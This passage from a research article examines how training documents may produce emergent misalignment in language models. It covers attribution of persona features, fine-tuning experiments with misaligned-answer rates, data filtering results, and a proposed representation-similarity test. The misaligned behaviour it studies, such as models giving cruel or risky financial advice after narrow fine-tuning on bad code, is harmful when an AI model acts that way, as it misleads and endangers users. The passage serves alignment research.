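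However, a document can rank highly even if the model didn't learn the feature from it. A feature for sarcasm will respond to a sarcastic blog that wasn't in the model's training data. Vetter and colleagues couldn't check whether the documents were in the models' training data because the developers haven't published that data. They used an open corpus as a substitute, and they describe the attribution as correlational.

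They then fine-tuned models on high-ranking documents to test whether this caused misalignment. They paired each document with a matching request, removed web formatting and kept the original content and tone. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When they instead used new requests and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents, the rate reached about 10% in two Gemma models, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Synthetic examples based on random documents had a smaller effect. At the same learning rate, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time with random documents and 10.4% with high-ranking ones.

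Both the content and the form of the documents therefore mattered. The failure of the human-written text isn't strong evidence against the association explanation, because fine-tuning an assistant on a web page is very different from learning from the same page in pretraining. The page might help form a representation of villains during pretraining but do little to make the assistant act like one during fine-tuning. The success of the synthetic text also doesn't show that the original documents created the feature. Vetter and colleagues say they didn't have the budget for the direct test, which would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining or midtraining.

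### When filtering by attribution fails

In a report on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee describe removing the examples that their attribution methods selected and then retraining the model. But the removed examples came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, and the pretraining corpus stayed the same. They started from OLMo-3 7B after its midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples. They looked for the sources of seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid.

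Researchers ranked the training examples by several methods, including influence estimates, comparisons of the model's internal activity and another language model's judgement. Removing the top 10% or 25% generally reduced a behaviour no more than removing the same number at random. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing a selected 10% of the examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the data also didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

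The same methods worked much better in a test where the source was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then removed half of the mixture:

| Method of choosing examples to remove | Share of harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence estimates | 71% | 12.2% |
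| Comparison of internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Another language model | 97% | 0.0% |

Attribution doesn't always fail. Rosser and Lee think that most of the seven behaviours already belonged to an assistant persona the model had learned in midtraining, and that almost any assistant-like example could bring out that persona. In support, they found that training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours. Filtering was somewhat more effective when they started from the model before midtraining.

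If they are right, earlier training had linked the behaviours so strongly that later filtering couldn't separate them. This resembles the association explanation, but the link would come from midtraining, which already included assistant-style examples, rather than from ordinary web text. Attribution might still work in pretraining, since it worked for the grammatical rules that Dai and colleagues studied, although the evidence for politeness or cruelty is probably more scattered.

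### Using the measures to check an altered corpus

In a retraining experiment, researchers could use internal measures to find out whether the altered corpus had changed the representation it was meant to change. Before narrow fine-tuning, they could give each model matched examples of bad and good code, and matched examples of bad and good advice, and calculate:

r = cos[ h(bad code) − h(good code), h(bad advice) − h(good advice) ]

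Here h is the average activity for each kind of example. A high r means the model represents bad code and bad advice as similar departures from good work. This measure avoids words such as "reckless", whose meaning alone could create a similarity. It can also be compared between models with different pretraining seeds, because each r is computed from two directions within the same model. The directions themselves usually can't be compared between models, since each network arranges its own dimensions.

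The researchers would then fine-tune all the models on the same bad code and compare the slopes of the probit lines:

| Is r lower in the unlinked models? | Is the slope lower? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The association affects both the representation and the spread |
| Yes | No | This similarity isn't what makes the habit spread |
| No | Yes | The corpus affects the spread in another way, or r missed the relevant change |
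| No | No | The corpus change failed, or the association doesn't matter |

A placebo removal should change neither measure. The continuation test described earlier could separate the two possibilities in the last row. Even the result in the first row wouldn't prove that the corpus affects the spread through the representation, because the corpus might change r and the spread independently. Copying the representation from a linked model into an unlinked one, as Yang and Park did in the city world, would test that more directly.

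Because persona directions form early, researchers could also use short pretraining runs to check whether r differs between the corpora before starting long ones. In OLMo-3, the effect of the "evil" direction had levelled off by about 12 billion tokens. Around 40 runs of that length would use as many tokens as one of Tice and colleagues' full pretraining runs. If r didn't differ in the short runs, researchers couldn't conclude much, because a link between careless code and cruel advice may take far longer to learn than a general idea of evil.
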